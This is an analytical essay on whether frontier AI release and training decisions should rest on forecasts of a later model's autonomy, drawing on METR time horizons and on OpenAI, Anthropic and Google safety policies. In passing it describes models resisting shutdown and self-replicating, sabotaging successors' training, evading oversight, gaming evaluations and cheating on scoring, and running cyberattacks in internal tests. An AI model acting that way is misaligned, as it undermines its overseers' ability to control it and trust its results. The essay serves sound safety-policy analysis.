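# Should AI release decisions rest on forecasts of the next model's autonomy?

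## What a release verdict is and how autonomy is measured

A release verdict is a developer's decision about whether to release an AI model and under what safeguards. Large developers make this decision for each frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, after testing whether it could contribute to severe harm. Part of the verdict concerns autonomy, the model's ability to carry out long pieces of work, especially building better AI, without a person directing each step. How far ahead developers should look when deciding is an open question, because the model under review may be safe enough even if the next one, a few months away, is not.

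OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2026, over hacking ability rather than autonomy. It had rated its model GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber capability, one step below Critical, the top level in its safety policy. Six weeks after METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its evaluation of Sol, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September 1 that Astra did meet that level. Sol's rating may have been correct, but it was a poor guide to the level OpenAI's models would reach by the end of the summer.

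On one view, a release decision should rest only on the capabilities and safeguards of the model under review (a current-model verdict), because testers can measure that model and the next one will get its own verdict. Forecasts can also miss a trend break (a jump in capability larger than the past trend predicts) or predict one that never happens.

The other view is that release decisions should rest on forecasts, because safeguards take time to build. If good security and monitoring take longer to build than the gap between one model and the next, a developer that waits for a dangerous test result will have the dangerous model before it has the protection. A forecast-based rule therefore requires action when a later model is likely to reach a dangerous level, even though the present one has not.

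The Astra case doesn't settle whether release decisions should rest on forecasts. OpenAI based its warning on test results and expert assessments of Astra itself, not on a projection from Sol, so a forecast-based rule would have had to take effect earlier. But the warning did come late enough to disrupt development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a temporary slowdown in scaling, including a two-week pause in some training, while staff strengthened monitoring and security. The slowdown was a response to both the Astra results and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

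The same difficulty had already arisen with autonomy itself. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research automation, meaning AI systems that do or greatly speed up the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, apparently in case the answer soon changed.

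### From test to release

In a frontier safety policy, a developer states in advance which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework dating from 2023, pairs each dangerous ability with the company's own plans and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, with a High and a Critical level for each. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, centres on "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Developers now also have legal requirements to consider, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document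 on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice.

All three policies depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The release process is roughly the same under each, so OpenAI's can serve as an example. Staff run evaluations meant to bring out the full extent of the model's abilities, because a half-hearted attempt at a test would reveal little about them. They then compare the results with the thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also cover development, and under the 2025 text OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership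 accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Google also assesses the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. For a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level, it prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that reaches none of these levels counts as acceptable without any of these steps, so the verdict depends heavily on the initial comparison with the levels.

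A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and described it as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level in its system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards (OpenAI, 2026).

For AI research automation the thresholds differ more than the procedures do:

| Developer | Threshold | What reaches it |
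|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
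| Google | Automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic | Automated AI R&D | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation |

Some of these conditions, including the one for Google's acceleration level, are met only once the speed-up has happened. OpenAI calls its own speed criterion a "lagging indicator", and a developer relying on it alone would be several months into the fast period before the verdict changed. OpenAI's High level partly addresses this delay. OpenAI's stated reason for the level is that the safety and security work needed at Critical must be well advanced by the time a model reaches High.

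Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to catch a model that might cross a critical level before the next full assessment. This kind of lower threshold is generally called an early-warning threshold, and it is meant to give the developer time to act before a model reaches the critical level. The distance between the two levels is the buffer.

### Why autonomy counts as a danger

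A sufficiently autonomous model might escape its developer's control and keep itself running. Evaluators usually call this ability rogue replication. OpenAI defines it as the ability to survive, make copies of itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, whether on instruction or on its own initiative. OpenAI treats the danger as a research topic and has no formal threshold for it, because it considers its account of how the harm would come about not yet mature.

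Sabotage requires less autonomy, and Anthropic's threshold for it mentions only "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, in a system that people rely on heavily and that has wide access to sensitive assets. In the near term, such a system is most likely to be found inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Google's lower-tier level for "stealth and situational awareness" addresses a similar possibility, that a model understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

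Speed would also be a problem, even with an obedient model. If AI systems do most of AI research, new capabilities could arrive faster than people can test for them and build protections. OpenAI worries that its oversight practices would no longer be enough to find and reduce new risks, including risks to human control of the system itself. Anthropic says that research automation alone could very quickly bring on every other threat in its policy. A forecast seems most valuable here, because the capability the verdict is meant to detect would itself shorten the time left to respond.

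### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is a numerical measure of autonomy, and much of the argument about trends depends on it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given probability. An agent here is a model plus software that lets it use tools and act over many steps.

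METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a computer can check. METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where no reliable human times exist, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

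METR then tunes the agent's tools and settings on a small practice set and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, about a thousand runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and rescore them where necessary. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

The results give a success rate at each task length, typically high for tasks of a few minutes and low for tasks of many hours. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% towards zero. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. One way to write it is

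p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success, t the time a human expert needs, and b the steepness of the fall. When t equals h the probability is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/b), which is always shorter. To take invented numbers, if h is four hours and b is 1, the agent has even odds on a four-hour task, an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on one of sixteen hours.

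In November 2025 METR used the measure in a verdict on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR found that the estimate was on trend and judged the model a low-risk step in terms of research automation and rogue replication. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve its text, which limited its independence as an evaluator.

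A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since anyone could split them into separate one-hour tasks.

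The more serious limits concern what the tasks leave out. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, which involve other people, unstated background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it graded their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. The human times come from people new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not correspond to a day's work by an experienced employee. Outside software the trends look similar but the horizons differ, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The measure still has some use for a release verdict. Software and machine learning are a large part of what AI researchers do, so it bears more directly on research automation than on, say, a model's ability to manipulate its overseers.

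A model's estimated horizon can also change when METR changes its tasks. METR (2026) introduced a larger task suite in January 2026, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Such revisions alter the doubling time, the time it takes the best models' horizon to double, and so any forecast that depends on it. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is a case of saturation, in which models do so well on a test that it no longer measures improvement. One substitute for the horizon is a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks.

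Developers therefore look at other evidence. Anthropic rated the research-automation risk of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as low because the model remained "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. Google may look at how much AI is speeding up its own research, reasoning that no outsider is likely to put significantly more effort into such speedups than Google does. METR has moved in the same direction, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying how much automation is accelerating progress inside each developer, what incidents have involved the developer's internal agents, and whether those agents could do serious harm unnoticed.

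### Effective compute and internal deployment

A developer's progress can be measured in effective compute, which counts both the computation spent on training and improvements in algorithms, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. In Anthropic's example, a year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple produces a ninefold "effective scaleup". Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which would fit two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the scaleup for that year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since engineers could double their output without doubling the rate of progress.

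Work on the next model also involves internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model, often before release or without any release. A verdict tied to the release date can miss this use. Google requires a review before "high-risk" internal deployments of models that reach its research-automation levels. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the risk from all its public models and some internal ones. The report covers an internal model if it could pose sabotage or research-automation risks well beyond those already covered, and automatically covers any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

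## Deciding what the verdict must cover: this model or the next one

Autonomy verdicts differ in how many models they cover. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. The argument, which METR (2026) reviewed in May, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but not stronger ones. An earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, which METR (2025) also reviewed, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope. In its own evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also considered what OpenAI might build over the following six months.

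METR tried to put an upper limit on the risk from further development, as well as from the model it had studied, because harm from research automation or rogue replication can happen before a developer releases anything. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) had already described its GPT-5 evaluation as covering "a new model, or near-future models". If METR is right, a developer that judges one model at a time is asking too narrow a question. Decent arguments on the other side are scattered across several authors' work, and some have to be reconstructed.

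### The case for judging only the present model

Testers can read a model's reasoning and ask an outsider to repeat their work only after the model has been trained. A release also gives customers only the tested model, so it seems natural to base the decision on evidence about that model.

This argument is a reconstruction, but Holden Karnofsky comes close to it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argues that people can agree to tie safeguards to a capability threshold without agreeing about the future. Someone who thinks the danger is close will expect the safeguards soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the commitment to require little more than some tests. A rule that required a shared forecast would lose that advantage.

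Under Karnofsky's version, though, a developer that cannot protect a model with the dangerous capability should not even store one. Karnofsky thinks this will probably mean pausing development once there are warning signs. To follow that rule, a developer would probably need some idea of what its next training run will produce. Testing the present model has also become less informative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release.

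Forecasts also have obvious problems. Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, which gives a developer little to plan around. METR had been making forward projections for only about eight months when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it said it could not rule out a trend break. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both expectations were well below what METR found, though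 the figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

A poor forecasting record is an odd reason to ignore the next model, however, because these forecasters erred by expecting too little. Less accurate forecasts also raise the chance that a model expected to stay below a dangerous level will cross it. Suppose a developer expects its next model to fall one point short of that level on some capability index, with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation of those errors is half a point, the chance of crossing is about 2%. If it is a full point, the chance is about 16%. The poor record therefore counts against confident reassurance at least as much as against precaution.

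Withholding a model as a precaution deprives users of its help, and Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work. It may also fail to prevent the danger, because the developer could keep training the successor with the same staff and computers. The world would then lose a safe product and still face the dangerous one. This argument is again a reconstruction. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) makes a related argument that if a company slows down alone before the evidence of danger is compelling, others will mostly see it as crying wolf. By then Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and had led the rewriting of its policy, though the post gives his personal views.

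One reply is that releasing a model does affect its successor. Sales pay for more computing power, and customers and investors come to expect something better within months. None of the sources here makes this argument in full, but the Carnegie paper warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. A commenter in a discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a chief executive has a huge incentive to approve a release, since refusing might endanger the company.

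The reply depends on how much one release speeds up the next model, and nobody has estimated that. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that the direct effect may be small. The acceleration METR found came from unreleased models that Anthropic's staff were using for their own research. Staff would still have had those models if Anthropic had withheld its public ones. Revenue is a weak reason to withhold a particular model that is safe, though it may be a good reason to worry about a company's overall pace.

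### Whether forecasts are easier to bend

A developer that dislikes what a forecast implies can revise it. Outsiders will struggle to object until the next model arrives, and even then they may not have the information to do so. For example, METR's six-month projection for OpenAI relied on assurances from the company that METR had not verified, and OpenAI supplied confidential information about the projection's assumptions.

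Promises about future models have also proved easy to drop. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025 without having done so. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for the fourth level. That policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign evaluations Anthropic had originally promised. Karnofsky argued in 2026 that binding commitments about the future are harder to get right than they once seemed, and can tie a company to measures that no longer help safety.

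But pressure can also bias verdicts on present models. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he denies that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, identify the same incentive and note that Anthropic's newer reports still rely largely on the company's own account of itself. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about Opus 4.6 involved no forecast of a stronger model, yet METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that it was not adequately supported.

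A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. This objection applies equally to conditions about tested and predicted models. How much the company loses when the condition is met seems to matter more. The present-model rule keeps one advantage, since an outsider with access can rerun a disputed test but may have to wait for the next model to check a disputed forecast.

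### The argument that a model is safe because it is incapable

A verdict on the present model is easiest to defend when the model is plainly too weak to do the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and illustrates it with an owner protecting a diamond from a robber. If the robber is an infant who cannot walk, the diamond is safe however badly its owner guards it. If the robber is an adult, the owner needs another argument. The owner could argue that the robber is in jail (control), that the robber would not steal (trustworthiness), or that the head of a security firm vouches for the arrangements (deference). For AI, deference would mean relying on a credible AI adviser's judgement, and no such adviser existed when the paper appeared.

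Arguing that a model is unable to cause serious harm is attractive because the developer does not then have to show that its monitoring works or that the model is aligned. In early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores as evidence of inability. The scores were already rising fast. Two months after the release of a test of correcting laboratory instructions, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on it, against about 79% for human experts. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, predicted that inability arguments would fail within the year.

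In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for biology because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. For research automation, the argument that models are not capable enough to pose a high risk has lasted longer, and Anthropic's low risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.1 still depended on how far the model fell short of the company's human researchers. For sabotage, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also allows a simple argument from capability limits while the risk is merely plausible. As that risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy says developers should add internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence that their models are not inclined to deceive.

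A model is not proven dangerous just because an inability argument no longer holds for it. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge only the present model, because a more careful study is more likely to finish after the developer has built a stronger one.

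Replacing an inability argument also takes work. Chan described moving from the claim that an AI cannot do dangerous things to the claim that it cannot do them while people watch it very closely. Developers then have to test the monitoring, for example by having a team act as a hostile model and try to get past the safeguards. Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready for this in early 2025. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also says that future systems may need very different arguments from current ones. A developer that relies on an inability argument therefore needs to estimate when that argument will stop working, so that it can have another one ready. That estimate is a forecast of a later model's capabilities, even if the developer never publishes it.

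### The case for looking ahead

Safeguards take a long time to build, as Anthropic's work on its third level shows. According to the Carnegie paper, the company had to hire much faster for several teams to have a reasonable chance of finishing the safeguards before it had models that needed them. Karnofsky writes that blocking dangerous biological requests required inventing a good filter, fitting it into Anthropic's products, handling complaints about wrongly blocked requests, deciding whether to grant customers the exemptions they asked for, and getting partner platforms to apply the same rules.

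The next step was far harder. In February 2026 Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing its higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. He saw no plausible way to meet that requirement in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.) If those estimates are roughly right, a developer that waits for a test result before starting work on security will be years late.

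Karnofsky draws a different lesson from the same experience. The distant requirement was so daunting that it did not produce good preparation. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky now favours targets that are ambitious but achievable. This seems right but incomplete. It implies that a forecast is most useful when the developer can build the safeguard in the time the forecast allows. When the developer can't, an early forecast still exposes the shortfall in time to ask for government help or plan a slower schedule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a similar warning from an earlier international assessment that, if capabilities leap suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible.

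METR's argument that models can cause harm before release is another reason to look ahead. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) contrasts AI with cars and toys, whose main risk is to the people who buy them. A powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or it could engage in sabotage or rogue replication. By August 2026, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model stronger than Claude Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*. The company had by then also disclosed cyberattacks by its models during internal tests.

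Defenders of current-model verdicts can answer much of this well by proposing earlier testing. METR itself says developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and it still considers testing before release necessary. A developer that did both would catch many of the internal dangers without predicting anything.

Theft is the main exception. A developer can end the risks from public or staff use of a model by stopping that use. But once it has trained the model, someone might steal the weights even if nobody uses the model again. METR therefore considers training much less reversible than either kind of use. A developer can test partly trained versions during training, but before training starts it has only a forecast. So METR's argument strongly supports using forecasts to decide whether to train a model, but gives rather less support for using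 them to decide whether to release one.

A verdict can also cover later models as long as they stay within a stated scope, an approach Anthropic tried in its 2025 sabotage report. This saves a developer from writing a new analysis for every small update, but the developer must be able to check the scope in advance. METR had trouble with this when it judged "incremental development" beyond GPT-5 to be safe, defining incremental as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. The definition was partly circular, because a model that made a dangerous leap would have fallen outside it, leaving the verdict formally correct but useless. METR recognized this and now prefers to define the scope by inputs such as calendar time and the growth of computing power. Its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered six months of development, assuming no exceptional breakthrough or increase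 in computing power.

### Four decisions a forecast might govern

Forecasts matter more for some of a developer's decisions than for others. A developer has to decide whether to release a finished model, whether to train a stronger one, how far to let its own staff and systems use a model, and how soon to prepare safeguards. Much of the disagreement about acting on forecasts comes from treating these decisions as one.

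The views conflict most over release, where a forecast-based rule could require a developer to withhold a model that everyone agrees is safe, because of what a different model might do. Few people defend this outright, and METR does not call for it in its 2025 article. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that models have begun to approach the established risk thresholds and that society must learn to refuse future releases. This reads as a call to stop later, more dangerous models rather than to withhold a safe one. The case for withholding a safe model rests mostly on the revenue argument, and there is little evidence for it.

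There is less disagreement about further training. The model it would produce does not exist yet, so a verdict on the present model can't settle the matter alone. METR wants developers to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which the Carnegie paper quotes, provided for pausing further development if the necessary protections were not ready. People who oppose such pauses usually object that one company pausing alone may achieve little, not that forecasts are irrelevant to training. Anthropic, for its part, promises to delay only when it has clear evidence of a lead over its competitors.

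Internal use is easier to handle without a forecast, because the developer can test the model first and withdraw it later. A forecast still matters when staff will use the model to build its successor. Giving a thousand engineers access is then partly a decision about how soon the next model will arrive, so the developer should have some idea of whether its safeguards can keep up.

There is little disagreement about using forecasts to prepare safeguards. The Carnegie paper suggests that a company should plan its staffing and security around the date it expects a dangerous capability to arrive. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for hardened security if the company reached its "high" risk level or was "forecasted to reach" it. Karnofsky, who argued for dropping Anthropic's implied promise to pause, is enthusiastic about its public roadmap of safety goals. If the forecast proves wrong, the company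 has better security than it needs for a while. Preparing early can take effort away from other work, and Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect more basic security. Even so, the company loses much less this way than by giving up a product or a training run.

### How likely is likely enough?

A simple rule from decision theory can put these costs on one scale. Let p be the chance that a model reaches the dangerous level before the safeguards are ready. If the developer acts and no such crossing would have happened, it has acted too early, at a cost of c. If it waits and the crossing happens, it has acted too late, at a cost of h. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p)c and the expected cost of waiting is ph. Acting is better when ph is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

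p > c / (c + h)

If acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early, the developer should act once the chance of a crossing exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In the earlier example, a developer that expected its model to fall one point short should wait if the standard deviation of its forecast errors is half a point (a 2% chance of crossing) and act if it is a full point (16%).

The answer depends heavily on h, and also on whether acting would work. If action prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the rule becomes p > c/(c + eh). In the table, c is fixed at 1.

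| Cost of acting too late (h) | Act above this chance if action prevents all the harm | Act above this chance if action prevents a third of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 20% | 43% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 19 | 5% | 14% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |

If withholding a safe model would not change its successor, as the objection holds, then e is close to zero and no forecast could justify withholding it. By contrast, if early security work costs 0.1 and would prevent a harm of 9, a chance of just over 1% is enough to justify the work. Finishing safeguards sooner also lowers p, because a crossing counts only if it happens before they are ready.

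METR's forecast for OpenAI shows how the rule might work. METR extended the past trend over six months and found that even the 97.5th percentile of its projection stayed below the capabilities it considered dangerous. If the trend held, the chance of a crossing was therefore less than 2.5%. With h at 9, the developer could wait unless it thought a trend break added more than about 7.5 percentage points. With h at 99, it would need p below 1%, and a bound of 2.5% could not establish that even if a trend break were ruled out.

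The rule treats the choice as happening once, but a developer can often wait a month, run another test and decide with better information, provided that the month doesn't use up the time it needs for safeguards. The rule also assumes that acting brings no loss when the danger turns out to be real. If the developer loses c either way, it should act only when p exceeds c/h. That raises the threshold only from 10% to 11% when h is nine times c, but it rules out acting altogether when h equals c. A false alarm may also make people less willing to believe the next one, and c doesn't include that loss unless someone adds it.

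The rule also leaves open whose losses count. The developer bears most of the loss from acting too early, while the public would bear most of the harm from acting too late. A company that counted only a ninth of that harm as its own would treat an h of 9 as an h of 1, and would wait until the chance of a crossing reached 50%. It could also delay acting, less openly, by lowering p, its estimate of that chance. With h at 9, lowering p from 12% to 8% would reverse the decision, and observing a single later model would not show which estimate had been right.

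## Setting an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level

A developer can make that kind of adjustment harder by committing to part of the forecast before it runs any tests. It sets an early-warning threshold and promises to act once a model reaches it. Testers still measure only the present model, and an outsider with access can repeat the measurement. The developer uses the forecast to decide how far below the dangerous level to set the threshold. It needs a wider buffer if it expects faster progress.

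*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treats the arrival of AI agents with strong research and engineering abilities as a "natural deadline" for preparing safety, security and governance measures. A developer can work out when preparation must start to meet that deadline, then set its early-warning threshold at the level of capability it expects its models to have on that date.

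### How wide the buffer needs to be

In the worst case, a model scores just below the early-warning threshold, and the developer's models cross it soon afterward. The developer doesn't find out until the next test, and the models keep improving while it prepares safeguards. The buffer between the threshold and the dangerous level therefore has to cover growth over the whole test interval plus the whole time needed to prepare safeguards.

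If the time horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. For a test interval of I months and a lead time of L months, the buffer is

B = 2^((I + L)/D)

and the early-warning threshold is the capability threshold divided by B. A developer that tests every six months and needs three months to prepare safeguards has nine months of growth to cover. To take an invented example, suppose the danger begins at a horizon of 40 hours:

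| Doubling time | Buffer | Early-warning threshold | Same threshold, allowing for measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 | 16.4 hours | 7.6 hours |
| 4 months | 4.8 | 8.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 105 days | 6.1 | 6.6 hours | 3.0 hours |

The last column uses the measurement error from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where the top of the plausible range (5 hours 50 minutes) was about 2.2 times the central estimate. If a model's true horizon could exceed the measured one by that factor, the buffer has to be 2.2 times as wide. This correction widens the buffer more than assuming a four-month doubling time instead of a seven-month one, so a developer with noisy tests may gain more from better measurement than from a better forecast.

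Choosing which doubling time to use is harder. A developer that uses its median estimate will have too narrow a buffer about half the time. The decision rule from the previous section suggests that if acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early, the developer should tolerate only a 10% chance of being late. It should therefore use a doubling time that it thinks has only a 10% chance of being too long. For example, a developer whose median estimate is seven months, but who sees a 10% chance of a doubling time below four months, should build a buffer of 4.8 rather than 2.4.

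The buffer is also very sensitive to acceleration, because halving the doubling time squares it. If time horizons began growing 1.9 times as fast, the speedup METR found in Anthropic's rate of improvement, a developer that had needed a buffer of 2.4 would need about 5.4. A warning about AI research automation is meant to guard against faster AI progress, so the buffer is likely to be most out of date when the developer most needs it.

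Growth is also uneven. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy, in 2023, that developers train models in discrete sizes and can overshoot a threshold they meant to stay below. One large training run could take a developer from below the early-warning threshold to above the dangerous level, even if it had carefully estimated the average rate of growth. Testing partly trained versions helps, though Anthropic noted that they may understate what the finished model can do.

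### Pausing instead of preparing early

Anthropic's 2023 policy is one of the few to quantify the buffer. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute and planned to test after every fourfold increase, so that even a model tested as late as the schedule allowed would still fall short of the dangerous level. For autonomy, that level was early signs that a model could self-replicate, which Anthropic defined as 50% success across a set of test tasks.

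A factor of four out of the sixfold margin covered the gap between tests. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's later example, effective compute takes about 7.6 months to increase fourfold. The remaining factor of 1.5 lasts only about 2.2 months, which is too short for anyone to build serious new security. Anthropic also planned tests every three months, which would often have given more notice.

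Anthropic didn't need to, because it had promised to pause training if a model reached the early warning before the next level of safeguards was ready. The spare margin was meant to let training continue while staff ran the tests. In the formula, a pause removes most of the lead time from the exponent, because the developer's models largely stop improving while it prepares the safeguards. Some growth would continue, since people keep finding better ways to use an existing model, and competitors would not have stopped. Even so, a developer that will reliably pause can use a much narrower buffer than one that won't.

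Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in 2026, for the reasons Karnofsky gave. Without that promise, the buffer must again cover the lead time, so the same protection requires an earlier warning. This becomes impractical for safeguards that take years. With a lead time of two years and a test every six months, the buffer is a factor of about 20 at a seven-month doubling time and 181 at a four-month one. If the danger began at 40 hours, the warning would have to come at about two hours in the first case and 13 minutes in the second. Frontier models passed both levels long ago. An early-warning threshold can give months of warning, but to protect against state-backed attackers, the developer would have to start work without waiting for any test result.

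### What crossing the line requires

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. The designs at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI differ considerably in what happens when a model crosses the lower line:

| Lower line | Level it is meant to precede | What the developer undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: warning-sign tests | The next safety level | Activate the next level's security measures if they are ready, and otherwise pause training |
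| Anthropic, 2025: software tasks of 2 to 8 hours | Automation of an entry-level researcher's work | Aim to have third-level security in place or nearly so, share a progress update, and start testing for the full threshold |
| Google: alert threshold | A Critical Capability Level | Assess how close the model is and how much risk it poses, then form and apply a response plan |
| Google: Tracked Capability Level for stealth | Research-automation levels, loosely | Assess misalignment risk periodically and add safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
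| OpenAI: High | Critical | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deployment |

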